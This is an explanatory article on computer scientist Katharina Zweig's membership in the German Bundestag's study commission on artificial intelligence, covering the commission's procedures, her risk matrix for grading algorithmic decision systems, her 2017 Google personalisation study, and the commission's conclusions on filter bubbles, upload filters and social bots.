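# Katharina Zweig in the German Bundestag's Commission on Artificial Intelligence, 2018–2020

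## What was the commission, and what was Zweig's place in it?

Katharina Zweig is a German computer scientist and a professor in Kaiserslautern, where she heads the Algorithm Accountability Lab, which studies how people use algorithms to judge other people. She also co-founded AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit organisation that investigates automated decisions. From September 2018 to October 2020 she was a member of the study commission on artificial intelligence of the Bundestag, the German federal parliament. *Prof. Dr. Katharina Anna Zweig*, the Science Media Center's profile for journalists, introduces her by both her laboratory and her commission seat. She was already well known outside her field. According to the London Speaker Bureau, an agency for public speakers, she and her AlgorithmWatch co-founders received the Theodor Heuss Medal in 2018. She received the Communicator Prize in 2019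 for explaining the ethical and political consequences of algorithms, and the Federal Cross of Merit in October 2025.

### How a study commission works

A study commission (*Enquete-Kommission*) is a temporary body in which members of parliament and outside experts study a broad subject and recommend action. The Bundestag added such commissions to its rules of procedure in June 1969. *Enquete-Kommissionen des Deutschen Bundestages* (Heyer and Liening 2004), a brochure for the general public, traces them to concern about the balance of power, because the government had enlarged its ministries and given them advisory boards, while parliament's ordinary committees had little capacity to gather specialist knowledge. A study commission collects existing knowledge but does no basic research. Its final report prepares the Bundestag's decisions, but it does not draft laws.

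Section 56 of the rules of procedure governs membership, and the Bundestag's *GO-BT* reproduces it with official rulings on its meaning. The parliamentary groups, each made up of members of one party or of allied parties, agree on the experts, and the president of the Bundestag appoints them. If the groups cannot agree, each names experts in proportion to its size. The guideline is no more than nine experts, but the groups may exceed it by agreement and routinely do. Heyer and Liening put the usual number at 11 to 13, so the AI commission's 19 experts were an unusually large number.

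A ruling of November 1999 gives appointed experts the same legal status inside the commission as members of parliament. Experts vote, submit motions and decide on the recommendations. Heyer and Liening name two exceptions: only a member of parliament may chair a meeting, and experts join delegation trips only in special cases.

Under the same equality, members vote on the report's recommendations, and those who disagree may write a dissenting opinion (*Sondervotum*), which becomes part of the report. A ruling of February 1998 extends this right to members who may advise but not vote. An earlier ruling, from March 1994, requires the report itself to set out the views of the commission and its minorities in full, so that nobody has to reconstruct them from hearing transcripts.

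According to Heyer and Liening, the parliamentary groups look for experts with a scientific reputation but also try to pick people whose general outlook supports the group's position, and the president can recall an expert if the nominating group asks. Their brochure also describes experts as much less attached to a party line than the parliamentarians, with hard arguments sometimes breaking out between experts and politicians of the same political leaning. This is a general description from 2004, written for the Bundestag itself, so it doesn't show how any one expert behaved in 2019. But given such disagreements, it is unsafe to infer an expert's opinions from the group that nominated her.

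### Mandate and timetable

In May 2018, the executive boards of the two governing groups, the Christian Democratic CDU/CSU and the Social Democratic SPD, issued a decision that listed questions for the future commission. It was published as the CSU-Landesgruppe's *Einrichtung einer Enquete-Kommission im Bundestag „Künstliche Intelligenz“* (2018). Some questions concerned industrial policy, including how Germany could take the lead in AI innovation and how research results could reach small and medium-sized firms. Others were closer to Zweig's field. The boards asked whether using AI is ethically indefensible, or ethically required, in some areas of life, and how far human authority over decisions is indispensable. They also wanted a "balanced debate", though one that would put the opportunities in the foreground.

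The Bundestag set up the commission on 28 June 2018. Its title in the May decision referred to "social responsibility and economic potential"; the final title referred to economic, social and ecological potential. The commission's mandate was to make concrete proposals for political decision-makers and identify where the state needed to act nationally, in Europe and internationally. The federal government's *Umsetzung der Handlungsempfehlungen aus der ersten Halbzeit der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a reply to questions from Green members of parliament, cites this wording and adds that the final report was due after parliament's summer recess in 2020.

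The commission's 19 members of parliament and 19 experts first met on 27 September 2018, with the Bundestag's president, Wolfgang Schäuble, present (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*, 2018). The subject was too broad for all 38 to handle together, so they divided it among six project groups, each of which wrote its own part of the report. The groups on the economy, the state and health met from February to September 2019, and the commission published summaries of their provisional results on 18 December 2019. The groups on work, mobility and media met afterwards. The full commission handled data, law, sustainability and other matters common to all six groups.

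Green members of parliament, including Anna Christmann, who chaired the project group on health, wanted the government to act on the first results immediately and sent it 25 questions. The government replied in April 2020 that it would not publicly assess interim findings or be guided by them before the final report was published.

That report appeared on 28 October 2020 as Bundestag paper 19/23700. In a selection of passages compiled for trade union readers, Schröder and Röspel (2020) count about 800 pages and 94 meetings of the full commission and its project groups combined. Lothar Schröder, a former board member of the union ver.di, was one of the commission's experts, and René Röspel, an SPD member of parliament, chaired the project group on work. The report opens with a cover report (*Mantelbericht*) on common matters such as data, discrimination, risk, law and ethics, followed by the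 reports of the six project groups. Members attached 71 dissenting opinions and 6 replies to them. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020), Röspel said that over the two years the 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled.

### Zweig's seat

The most exact record of Zweig's position is the Bundestag's *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), a list of members by parliamentary group, dated 12 June 2020. It lists her under DIE LINKE, the Left party, as a deputy member of project groups 2 (AI and the state) and 6 (AI and media).

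| Project group | Chair | DIE LINKE: full member | DIE LINKE: deputy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. AI and the economy | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo |
| 2. AI and the state | Anke Domscheit-Berg (DIE LINKE) | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Katharina Zweig |
| 3. AI and health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | Petra Sitte | Achim Kessler |
| 4. AI and work, education, research | René Röspel (SPD) | Jessica Tatti | Florian Butollo |
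| 5. AI and mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | Anke Domscheit-Berg | Andreas Wagner |
| 6. AI and media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | Petra Sitte | Katharina Zweig |

Both assignments suited her work. Project group 2 covered public administration, security and infrastructure. Zweig's laboratory studies algorithmic decision-making systems that assess people at important points in their lives. Project group 6 covered social media, opinion formation and democracy. She had examined how far Google personalised its search results before the 2017 federal election.

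This list strongly suggests, but does not prove, that DIE LINKE nominated Zweig. On 11 September 2018 the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018) announced the four experts the parliamentary group would send: the roboticist Sami Haddadin, Schröder, Lena-Sophie Müller of the digital network D21 and the lawyer Jan Kuhlen. The same four are in the SPD's row in 2020. The other rows have seven experts for the CDU/CSU and two each for the AfD, the FDP, DIE LINKE and the Greens, which together with the SPD's four accounts for all 19. So the rows very probably show who proposed whom, and DIE LINKE's two experts were Zweig and the labour researcher Florian Butollo.

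None of this means she was a member of the party, since Section 56 does not require party membership. The SPD's choice of a roboticist and a union official shows the kind of background a parliamentary group was looking for.

In a full commission, only the parliamentarians have deputies. Heyer and Liening write that these deputies may attend and speak, but vote only when they stand in for an absent full member. The AI commission's project groups also let experts deputise for politicians. If they otherwise kept to the usual rule, Zweig could take part in every discussion of both her groups, and could vote in project group 2 when Domscheit-Berg was absent and in project group 6 when Sitte was.

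Zweig's title of "deputy" seems to reflect how a small parliamentary group shared out its seats, and is little evidence of anyone's standing as an expert. Each project group had 13 full members, five from the CDU/CSU, three from the SPD, two from the AfD and one from each of the remaining parliamentary groups. DIE LINKE therefore had one vote in each project group, and in the two where Zweig served it gave that vote to a member of parliament. The Greens likewise made both of their experts deputies. The FDP, which also had one seat per project group, made its experts Aljoscha Burchardt and Andrea Martin full members wherever they served. A full seat for Zweig would not have changed the majority, since the governing parties had eight of the 13 votes.

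In the full commission, by contrast, Zweig was one of 38 members and had her own vote. The full commission was responsible for the cover report, including its chapters on risk, law and ethics. She therefore had stronger formal rights over the common chapters than over the two project group reports closest to her research.

The list shows that Zweig held the deputy's seat in June 2020, about nine months after project group 2 had finished its main round of meetings. It is likely but not certain that she had held it since the first meeting in February 2019.

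### Her statement on appointment

On 25 September 2018, two days before the first meeting, Zweig commented on her appointment. Wiley Industry News carries an English version in *Computer scientist at the University of Kaiserslautern in the Enquete Commission* (2018). She welcomed the mix of people, saying that the experts covered a wide range of knowledge and that many of the members of parliament had experience with information technology, which she thought was a good basis.

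Her main point was that Germany should secure the freedom to shape AI now, both to stay innovative and create attractive jobs and to keep social and humane choices open. The translation is clumsy ("we set aside the design freedom for AI today"), but the rest of the sentence makes the meaning clear enough. She did not commit herself to any particular rule or institution in the statement, and the commission's official programme also paired economic with social aims. The word "today" is perhaps the most telling, because she was arguing that room for decision can shrink if nobody uses it.

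### Why authorship is hard to trace

Two years later, on 28 September 2020, the commission presented its work at a public event that was broadcast live. The programme, the Bundestag's *Mit Künstlicher Intelligenz jetzt Zukunft gemeinsam gestalten!* (2020), lists nine of the 19 experts on three panels, and Zweig is not among them. Burchardt, Müller and the media economist Jörg Müller-Lietzkow were on the panel on society, the state and media, which covered the subjects of both her project groups. Butollo spoke on the panel about work, and Sitte summed up for DIE LINKE. Ten experts were not on any panel, so Zweig's absence is weak evidence about her role in the commission's work over the previous two years.

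The written results are no easier to attribute to individual members. The project groups' interim summaries give the majority's position and name no authors. A footnote in the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Wirtschaft“* (2019), the summary from the group on the economy, records the view of "a minority" that only AI which serves the common good deserves public funding, not AI as such. The footnote does not identify the members of this minority. The later summaries have the same form. For example, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Arbeit, Bildung, Forschung“* (2020), from September 2020, presents its provisional results as those of the group.

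The final report attaches names to the dissenting opinions, which the dissenters sign, but not to the arguments in the majority text. A member who persuaded all 37 colleagues would therefore be harder to find in the report than one who persuaded none. Spokespersons of the parliamentary groups also met to prepare the commission's decisions. The 1999 ruling forbids them to decide in its place, but wording could also change at that stage.

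If a recommendation resembles Zweig's risk matrix, her scheme for deciding how much oversight an algorithmic decision-making system needs, that does not establish that she drafted it. She may have, but another member may have read her work, which was public, or the idea may have come through the government's Data Ethics Commission, whose results the study commission also evaluated.

A signed text by Schröder and Röspel is better evidence. It includes a table in which Schröder alone compares the final report with 21 demands of his union. He marks 15 as met, four as partly met and two as not met. The two unmet demands are state-supported part-time training and protection for whistleblowers. The table can be quoted as Schröder's judgement of the result, but it doesn't show which of the 15 he brought about himself.

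## How did Zweig and the commission want to grade the risk of AI systems?

Zweig presented her risk matrix in the slides *Wer soll richten* ("Who should judge"), which quote Wolfgang Schäuble's speech at the commission's first meeting. The slides cover algorithmic decision-making systems, meaning software that scores people or sorts them into classes, as credit agencies and car insurers do. She concentrated on systems that learn their rules from data. She called these "plan B" because developers turn to them where no simple rules exist, and she argued that the patterns they find are only statistical.

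One of Zweig's examples was COMPAS, software that the US justice system uses to predict whether offenders will commit another crime. When it put people in its high-risk category, it was right only half the time for ordinary crimes and a fifth of the time for serious ones. Another example was an American system for identifying terrorists, with an advertised false-positive rate of 0.008%. Among 55 million people, that rate produces 4,400 innocent suspects in a search for a few hundred terrorists, so Zweig estimated that fewer than 20% of the people it flagged would be terrorists. An error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of risk, which also depends on how many people a system judges and what happens to those it misjudges.

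### The two axes

One axis of Zweig's risk matrix is the total harm from wrong judgments. The other runs from a market with many providers, where people can easily switch, to a monopoly.

Krafft and Zweig (2019) worked out the scheme in detail in *Transparenz und Nachvollziehbarkeit algorithmenbasierter Entscheidungsprozesse*, an expert report for the Federation of German Consumer Organisations. They calculate total harm as the sum of the harms to all misjudged individuals, plus any harm to society beyond that sum. They call this additional harm "superlinear", meaning that it can grow faster than the number of errors. For example, a false story in a news feed wastes a few seconds of each reader's time, but many false stories can destroy trust in a government. With credit scores, both kinds of harm are large. A reliable borrower with a bad score may be unable to build a house, and if the scores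 are too generous, banks will eventually stop lending.

They also redefined the second axis as the possibility of re-evaluation, or how easily a person can get a second judgment, whether from a competitor or by appealing to a human. For example, some German states had already automated the checking of annual income tax returns. Taxpayers can't take their return to another tax office, but they can object, and then a caseworker looks at it again. The change makes a big difference for public authorities, because nearly all of them are monopolies. The original axis would put them all at the bad end, but on the new one an authority can improve its position by offering a real appeal.

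Each use of a system has its own position on the matrix, so the same software can have several. Krafft and Zweig point out that the technique that picks clothing advertisements can also pick advertisements for untested medical treatments, where a bad suggestion could seriously hurt a vulnerable person. Teenagers and adults can reject YouTube's automatic video suggestions, but a toddler can't, so the possible harm to a toddler is much greater even though the software and data are the same. This is why they reject an "algorithm TÜV", a body that would approve algorithms the way Germany's technical inspection associations approve cars.

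### Five classes of duties

Krafft and Zweig divide the matrix into five classes. Each class includes all the duties of the classes below it.

| Class | Duties | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No standing duties; an investigation if someone suspects harm | Personalised clothing advertisements |
| 1 | Name the quality measure, the result and the learning method; describe the system's role in the decision; provide an interface for black-box tests | Google's search engine, as long as it personalises little |
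| 2 | Name the training and input data; let inspectors recalculate the quality figures | Personalised job advertisements |
| 3 | Give inspectors the training data and access to the learning process; use only explainable methods | Choosing which voters see which election advertisements |
| 4 | No learning system, or only with a provably sufficient overall benefit | Possibly advertisements for untested medical treatments |

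In a black-box test, inspectors feed data into a system and draw conclusions from the output, without seeing how the system works inside. As a rule of thumb, Krafft and Zweig put a system in at least class 1 if it is involved in a social decision subject to legal requirements. They put job advertisements in class 2 because a system might show some jobs only to young people, which could be illegal age discrimination. To detect this, inspectors need to know whether the inputs include age or something that stands in for it.

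In class 3, inspectors must be able to repeat the training or audit the code. Publishing the code isn't enough. In 2017 the French authorities released their software for calculating income tax, which had more than 17,000 variables and about 1,000 functions. It was written in their own programming language, and they didn't release the compiler needed to run it, so outsiders had to write one at a hackathon. Class 3 also limits the choice of method. According to Krafft and Zweig, most AI researchers would accept linear and logistic regression and single decision trees as explainable, if the data don't have too many dimensions, but not neural networks as they stood in 2019.

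They are less definite about class 4. In their overview they allow a learning system in this class if its overall benefit provably outweighs the risk, but in the detailed description they say some settings are so risky that nobody should use a learning system there, and they leave it to society to decide which ones.

### Two systems on the matrix

An online shop's product recommender is in class 0 because its risk is low on both axes. A bad suggestion wastes a few seconds of the customer's time and does no significant harm to society. If the suggestions stay bad, the customer can go to another shop, and the lost sales give the first shop a reason to improve them. If someone suspects that the shop advertises more expensive goods to one group of people than to another, investigators can compare the average prices and test whether the difference is larger than chance would explain. If it is,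 the system may move up to class 1, where its operator must provide a testing interface.

Zweig's slides include the classification of unemployed people as an example, and Krafft and Zweig write that their scheme applies equally in the welfare system. They don't work through the case of an authority that scores benefit claimants to decide who gets a training course or a payment, but their criteria largely determine how it would be graded.

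A wrong score can seriously harm an individual, since it may cost them money they live on. It may also harm society if one faulty model disadvantages the same group in every office that uses it. On the second axis, claimants have no other provider, so their only recourse is to appeal. Social law governs the decision, which puts the system in at least class 1. The danger of discrimination is at least as great as with job advertisements, which suggests class 2. If the score effectively determines who gets a payment, their criteria seem to me to put the system in class 3.

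An appeal lowers the risk only if the official who hears it judges the case independently. Krafft and Zweig expect people who work with such systems to hand over responsibility and follow the machine more and more. If a caseworker confirms nearly every score, the claimant gets no independent review, and the system stays close to the monopoly end of the scale.

### Project group 2's rules for the state

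Project group 2, on AI and the state, of which Zweig was a deputy member, published its provisional recommendations in December 2019. It wanted a mandatory risk classification for all machine-learned systems that the state uses, with transparency duties that depend on a system's risk class. It also called for regular checks for discrimination and a right to object to an AI system's recommendations. It did not want any learning system to exercise administrative discretion, the room for choice that a law leaves to an authority.

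Like the matrix, the first two recommendations call for classifying systems first and then deriving the duties. This similarity doesn't show who drafted them. The right to object also fits the matrix's second axis, because it gives people another judgment when they can't turn to another provider.

The rule on discretion depends instead on the kind of decision and applies however small the harm. The group also had a narrower scope than Krafft and Zweig, who wanted one general legal approach for both companies and authorities. They feared that separate rules in consumer, labour, tax and university law would be harder to understand and enforce.

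The members could not agree on whether the state may use systems of the highest class at all, and Krafft and Zweig also waver on this question in their own text. Those who would allow an exception can argue that a large benefit may justify a large risk. But the authority that wants the system would usually also present the evidence of its benefit, and the people who bear the risk cannot turn to another authority instead.

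A classification duty would cover many systems. A January 2024 inquiry by Die Linke found more than 200 AI applications in use across the federal government's area of responsibility, according to a later Bundestag paper.

### What the full commission recommended

The cover report, on which Zweig had a full vote, is more cautious about regulation. In chapter 4.5, which Schröder and Röspel excerpt, the commission warns against a general suspicion of AI systems and wants to confine requirements to high-risk uses. It says demands for transparency should depend on how critical a system is in each case. The commission also wants Germany to press for a common EU strategy on risk, with certification, approval procedures and voluntary commitments, and to promote practical risk management in companies and authorities.

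In both Zweig's matrix and chapter 4.5, duties should rise with risk, and a system's risk depends on how it is used. The two differ on systems in the middle of the scale. Krafft and Zweig would impose some duties from class 1 upwards, so the provider of a search engine with modest risks would still have to offer a testing interface. If requirements apply only to high-risk uses, whoever sets the threshold decides whether that provider has any duties. The commission's call for certification and approval is also in tension with Krafft and Zweig's rejection of an algorithm TÜV, although the two are compatible if the certificate covers one specific use.

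Chapter 5.6, on public administration, starts from Article 19(4) of Germany's constitution, the Basic Law, which guarantees that people can challenge acts of the state in court. To review a discretionary decision, a court must know the considerations behind it. For such decisions, an authority can therefore use only systems that reveal those considerations. In the commission's view, neural networks and learning systems did not yet do so, unlike older expert systems with fixed rules written by people. An authority can fully automate a decision only where a statute expressly allows it and the law prescribes a fixed result once certain conditions are met.

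This argument is stronger than an appeal to harm because it doesn't require anyone to estimate the harm. It is also more conditional than project group 2's rule, since it would no longer apply if a learning system could show its reasons. Krafft and Zweig note, as the commission's passage does not, that a single decision tree is a learned model that people can read. It is less clear whether that would satisfy a court. The tree shows which rule produced the result, but the rule comes from past cases, and discretion requires the authority to consider the case in front of it.

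The commission also looked at systems that only advise a caseworker, which no statute regulated at the time. It argued that the need for a legal basis depends on whether the advice itself burdens the person concerned. The more often caseworkers follow the advice, the stronger the case for a statute. This raises the question about the benefit claimant's appeal again, which the commission treated as one for empirical research.

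### Cost and foresight

The main argument for graded rules is that inspectors' time and companies' money are limited. Krafft and Zweig consider it wasteful and harmful to examine a clothing recommender as strictly as a medical system. They accept that high compliance costs hold back innovation, and want each level of duties to apply to as few systems as possible.

Critics can reply that even a graded scheme burdens firms, since they have to find out which class their systems are in. The governing parties, the CDU/CSU and SPD, had similar worries, and in a September 2020 motion in the Bundestag they asked for regulation that would allow highly valued start-ups to stay in Europe. The burden is close to zero for class 0, because Krafft and Zweig don't even require registration, which the German Informatics Society had proposed for all such systems. It is heavier for a small firm with a system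 in class 2 or 3. Krafft and Zweig also penalise secrecy by assuming the worst case where information is lacking. They put Facebook's news feed in class 2 because outsiders could hardly study how far it was personalised. This encourages companies to disclose more, but a company might well call it the general suspicion that the commission wanted to avoid.

Estimating harm in advance is harder, as an example from Krafft and Zweig shows. A survey found that 35% of Ryanair passengers who didn't pay extra for their seats sat apart from their group, compared with an average of 18% across airlines. This seemed only an annoyance until the Royal Aeronautical Society studied evacuations and found that separated family members try to reach each other, sometimes against the flow to the exits, and slow everyone down. Grading the seating software by passengers' complaints would have put it in far too low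 a risk class.

Harm can also change after a system is graded. Krafft and Zweig see no wider social harm in car insurance that monitors driving, as long as customers can choose an ordinary policy. If that choice disappeared, they write, the assessment would change drastically and might even justify a ban. Opinions about harm also differ. The Chinese government, for example, would see far less harm in its planned Citizen Score than a democracy would. Krafft and Zweig therefore propose grading systems in workshops with consumer groups, companies, politicians and lawyers, and reassessing them when suspicions arise.

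That helps with disagreement, but the scheme is weakest where a system looks harmless and isn't. Reassessment depends on someone noticing a problem, and class 0 has no register or testing interface to help them. Requiring a short registration for class 0 systems would reduce this weakness with only a modest burden, and on this point the German Informatics Society seems to have the better argument. Krafft and Zweig called the matrix a first attempt, and their most urgent recommendation was to test whether it is useful.

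### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, also grades systems by their use. Its levels are unacceptable, high, transparency and minimal risk, with separate rules for general-purpose AI. The top and bottom levels resemble Krafft and Zweig's classes 4 and 0. The main difference is that the Act relies largely on lists of uses, so a provider can look up its obligations, and the number of competitors does not affect the grade. Under Annex III, systems that authorities use to assess eligibility for essential public benefits are high-risk, and the matrix would give them a similar grade.

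The resemblance is not evidence that the German commission influenced the Act, because the commission wrote its recommendations on risk partly in response to the European Commission's white paper on AI. The European Commission published the white paper in February 2020, eight months before the German commission's final report.

Some of the Act's bans concern the state directly, including a general ban on real-time remote biometric identification. A Bundestag paper lists this ban among the first binding EU rules on AI in internal security. The bans have applied since February 2025, but in March 2026 AlgorithmWatch (2026), the organisation Zweig co-founded, objected that Germany could not yet enforce them effectively. The supervisory structure, due by August 2025, did not exist, so citizens had nowhere to complain.

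An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An authority that scores benefit claimants will therefore not have to meet these duties before December 2027.

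## What did the commission conclude about filter bubbles, social bots and automatic filters?

When Zweig joined the commission, she had already studied one of the main questions for project group 6, on AI and media. Before the federal election of 24 September 2017, her laboratory and AlgorithmWatch collected Google results from volunteers to find out whether different people saw different results. Six of Germany's state media authorities commissioned the work. The main result, which Wiley Industry News included in its notice of her appointment, was that only one or two links differed on average in searches for politicians.

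The study tested the filter bubble theory that the internet activist Eli Pariser put forward in 2011. He feared that personalised services would mostly show people what fits their existing views, until each group had its own set of facts. *What did you see?* (Krafft, Gamer and Zweig 2019) breaks this theory into four conditions. A service must tailor its selection to individuals, the selections must overlap very little, the content must be political and one-sided, and its users must rarely turn to other sources. The study measured the first condition. If a search engine hardly personalises its results, it can't produce a filter bubble of Pariser's kind, even if the content is political and people read nothing else.

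### The Google study

Volunteers installed a plug-in in Chrome or Firefox. Every four hours, if the browser was open, the plug-in searched Google for seven parties and nine leading politicians and sent the first page of results to a server. The searches ran in the volunteers' own browsers, so Google could personalise them as usual. People installed the plug-in 4,384 times. An error in the first Firefox version made 34% of the donated links unusable. After further cleaning, the team had 315,197 result lists from 1,759 users.

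The team compared pairs of these lists for the same search term at the same time and counted the links they shared. For Alexander Gauland, a leading AfD politician, a list had 9.06 links on average and two lists shared 7.21, so 1.85 links differed. Krafft and colleagues call this difference the space for personalisation. It is an upper limit on personalisation because it also includes differences with other causes. It ranged from about 0.5 to 2 links for politicians and was larger for parties, with a maximum of about 4.5 for the CSU, which stands for election only in Bavaria. The differences shrank when the team compared only users in Berlin, which suggests that Google adapted its results more to places than to individuals.

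The links also came in a similar order. Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 for reversed lists to +1 for identical ones, was mostly above 0.8 for politicians and 0.7 for parties. Comparing the lists position by position exaggerates the differences in the lower half of the page, because a single extra link near the top moves every link below it down a place. By that comparison, the first link in a party search differed in 7% of pairs of German users and the tenth in 87%.

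The donors were volunteers, many of whom had probably heard of the project through its media partner, Spiegel Online. Krafft and colleagues admit that the donors may not be representative, but assume that a representative group would have given much the same result. The team couldn't control who was logged in to a Google account. It also left out the "top stories", up to three news items that Google sometimes puts above the ordinary results, because some lists had them and others didn't. This omission matters because Pariser was worried about news in particular.

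All 16 search terms were also plain names. Someone who searches for a politician's name together with an accusation may get very different results from someone who searches for the name alone, even without personalisation. The study therefore provides good evidence about one search engine and one kind of search in 2017, but little about Facebook or YouTube.

### Filter bubbles in social media

Project group 6 met from October 2019 to July 2020. The journal version of the Google study appeared in that period, on 16 December 2019. The group's majority set out its provisional results in a summary dated 7 September, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“* (2020). The commission released it on 25 September, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Arbeit mit KI und trotz KI* (2020).

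The group wrote that nobody had yet systematically analysed whether and how filter bubbles form in social media in Germany and Europe, or how they affect opinions in the long run. Zweig's study didn't fill this gap, because it was about a search engine rather than social networks. In *What did you see?*, an earlier and longer report on the same project, Krafft, Gamer and Zweig (2018) had pointed out the same gap. They considered a study of social networks urgent after Donald Trump's election in 2016, but the networks didn't offer adequate interfaces for one.

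In passages of the final report that Schröder and Röspel reproduce, the group went further and rejected the filter bubble in the absolute form that Pariser had described. It thought that other structures of communication could influence public opinion more than algorithmic filtering does, and that bubbles arise partly because people like to have their opinions confirmed. These views fit the Google study well. But in the same chapter the group also wrote that personalised news sources can be assumed to prevent constructive debate with people of other political views, and it cited a University of Ulm study that found the greatest risk among people who get their news only from social media feeds. The claim about constructive debate is stronger than the group's own account of the evidence allows, and it reads like a compromise between members who disagreed.

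The group wanted the state to wait to regulate until researchers had reliably established the extent of filter bubbles and their effects on society. Krafft and Zweig, by contrast, would grade a system more strictly if its operator withholds information. Waiting prevents the state from regulating a danger that may turn out to be small. However, the companies hold most of the data that could prove the danger, so they can delay regulation by not sharing it.

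Another of the group's recommendations is closer to the matrix. The group wanted to assess how critical each recommender system is, and suggested that the level might rise with the number of users, the degree of personalisation and the presence of specially protected people such as children. The mention of children recalls Krafft and Zweig's example of toddlers on YouTube. But the group's criteria don't include the matrix's second axis, the possibility of re-evaluation.

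The group did not want to wait for more research before acting on political microtargeting, in which campaigns use personal data to choose who sees which advertisement. It recommended setting a binding limit on the behavioural data that campaigns may use and telling users why they had received an advertisement. Krafft and Zweig, who put the same practice in class 3, would rely on inspections and explainable methods instead.

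### Access for researchers

Because evidence was lacking, the group wanted large intermediaries to be required to open their interfaces and give journalists, researchers and market regulators access to the data. Lawmakers would first have to decide who may see which data and what duties come with access. The group repeated the request in its passages on filter bubbles, microtargeting and bots. A draft of a new media treaty between the German states would require search engines and social networks to disclose how they select content, but the group considered this only a first step.

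This is the closest match with Zweig's work. In 2018, Krafft and colleagues had proposed that their method could be used on social networks if suitable interfaces existed. On Facebook, for example, researchers would see the news reports and political advertisements in a user's timeline but not private messages from friends. This would also partly answer the group's question about who should have access to which data.

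However, no source shows that the recommendation came from Zweig. The summary doesn't mention the Google study, and any of the eight experts in the group could have asked for better access to data, which many researchers wanted. The Google study also used a different method, data donation, which needs the users' consent but not the company's, so researchers can check a search engine from the outside. An official interface could provide much more data, but the company would run it and could restrict it. The two methods would work best together, because researchers could use donated data to check whether the official data are complete.

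### Upload filters and hate speech

An upload filter checks files before a platform publishes them. These filters were controversial at the time because Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive obliges platforms to act against the upload of protected works without permission. The group separated two tasks that the public debate often mixed up. The first is to recognise that a clip comes from a particular film or song, which the group considered largely solved, even if someone has mirrored the picture or added noise. The second is to decide whether the upload is illegal, which depends on the context and on any licences. The group was convinced that filters couldn't do this reliably, and strongly advised against using them routinely without human control.

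The group reached a similar conclusion about hate speech. German law required large networks to remove presumably illegal posts within 24 hours of a complaint, and the networks used algorithms because there were so many posts. The group found that automatic filters failed above all in borderline cases such as irony, parody, quotation, and words that mean something different within a particular social group. It accepted filters for pre-sorting but wanted people to make the final decision, especially when a post might be a crime.

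Zweig's published argument about the system for identifying terrorists also supports this caution. Suppose that 1,000 of a million comments are hateful, and a filter catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It then flags 900 hateful comments and 9,990 harmless ones, so more than nine out of ten flagged comments are harmless. Such a filter could still be very useful to human reviewers, who would have to read about 11,000 comments instead of a million. If it blocked comments automatically, it would mostly silence people who had done nothing wrong. The group warned of the same danger, that immature filters could block too much, but it didn't give a similar calculation.

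### Journalism, criticism and dissent

The group saw automated journalism as limited to programs that filled text templates with weather data or sports results, and expected research, interviews and commentary to remain human work for the time being. It recommended consistent labels for AI-generated texts, because the credibility of journalism depends partly on the author's name. It also wanted an independent institution to help newsrooms, police and others check whether recordings are genuine.

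Hoffmann (2020) found these answers unconvincing in *Nicht besonders clever*, an article in the weekly *Jungle World*. She pointed out that the group proposed changes to competition law and possibly a digital tax to protect media diversity, but didn't explain what the tax should look like. She also noted that the commission couldn't agree on the "algorithm TÜV" demanded by the SPD, which Krafft and Zweig had also rejected. Her criticism of the tax proposal is fair, but her broader claim that none of the project groups developed concrete measures goes too far. Labels for AI texts and a limit on data for microtargeting are fairly concrete, even if the group left the details to lawmakers.

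Schröder and Röspel don't name the signers of any dissenting opinions in their selection on media, so it is unclear whether Zweig signed one on this subject. According to Hoffmann, DIE LINKE was the only parliamentary group that abstained on the report as a whole. Its member Petra Sitte objected that the report defined Germany's development merely as competition with the United States and China. The group's abstention doesn't show how Zweig voted or whether she disagreed with the chapter on media.

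### Social bots, then and now

A social bot is a program that poses as a person on a social network, usually to influence opinion. The group consulted researchers, security authorities and civil society organisations, and received very different answers. The group judged that a bot was highly unlikely to influence a political debate by constantly posting automatically generated content. It argued that such debates depend too much on context and that the terms people use keep changing.

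One of the sceptics was Florian Gallwitz, a professor in Nuremberg with experience in pattern recognition and dialogue systems. In *Stellungnahme zum Themenkomplex „Social Bots“* (2020), apparently written for the commission, he reports that he had searched Twitter for over a year without finding a single social bot. In one test, the detection tool Botometer classified 270,000 of 520,000 followers of German parties as bots. He examined a sample of 109 of these accounts, and none looked automated. This is strong evidence against the tool, but weaker evidence that no bots existed. Even if 2% of the flagged accounts, or 5,400, had been bots, a sample of 109 would have missed them all about one time in nine.

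Gallwitz's first main argument was that chatbots couldn't hold a political conversation. Mitsuku, a prize-winning chatbot, had taken its programmer 13 years and 350,000 lines of code, and the first searching question usually revealed that it was a machine. His second was that automation defeats its own purpose, because accounts that post dull, repetitive messages lose followers. The group's reasoning resembles the first argument, but its summary names no experts, so this doesn't prove that the group relied on him. The Google study doesn't deal with bots, and nothing connects Zweig to this judgment.

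By 2026 the group's first argument was out of date, because language models could follow the context of a political debate and argue well.

Persuasion in conversation differs from mass posting, though, because the person pays attention and the system can respond to their objections, while a post competes with thousands of others.

Better language models only partly weaken Gallwitz's second argument, which is about posting. They can write livelier posts than the programs of 2020, but an account still has to compete with many talented human users for followers. Gallwitz also doubted that masses of accounts without followers could push a message into Twitter's trends, because the ranking seemed robust against such simple tricks.

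The group's conclusion about mass posting is therefore still defensible, but because of the problem of reach, not for the reason the group gave. A bot that poses as a human could now also answer individual users at length, combining the reach of a social network with the persuasive power of a conversation. The group didn't consider this possibility in its summary, although it warned in the final report that AI could theoretically produce fake news in large quantities.

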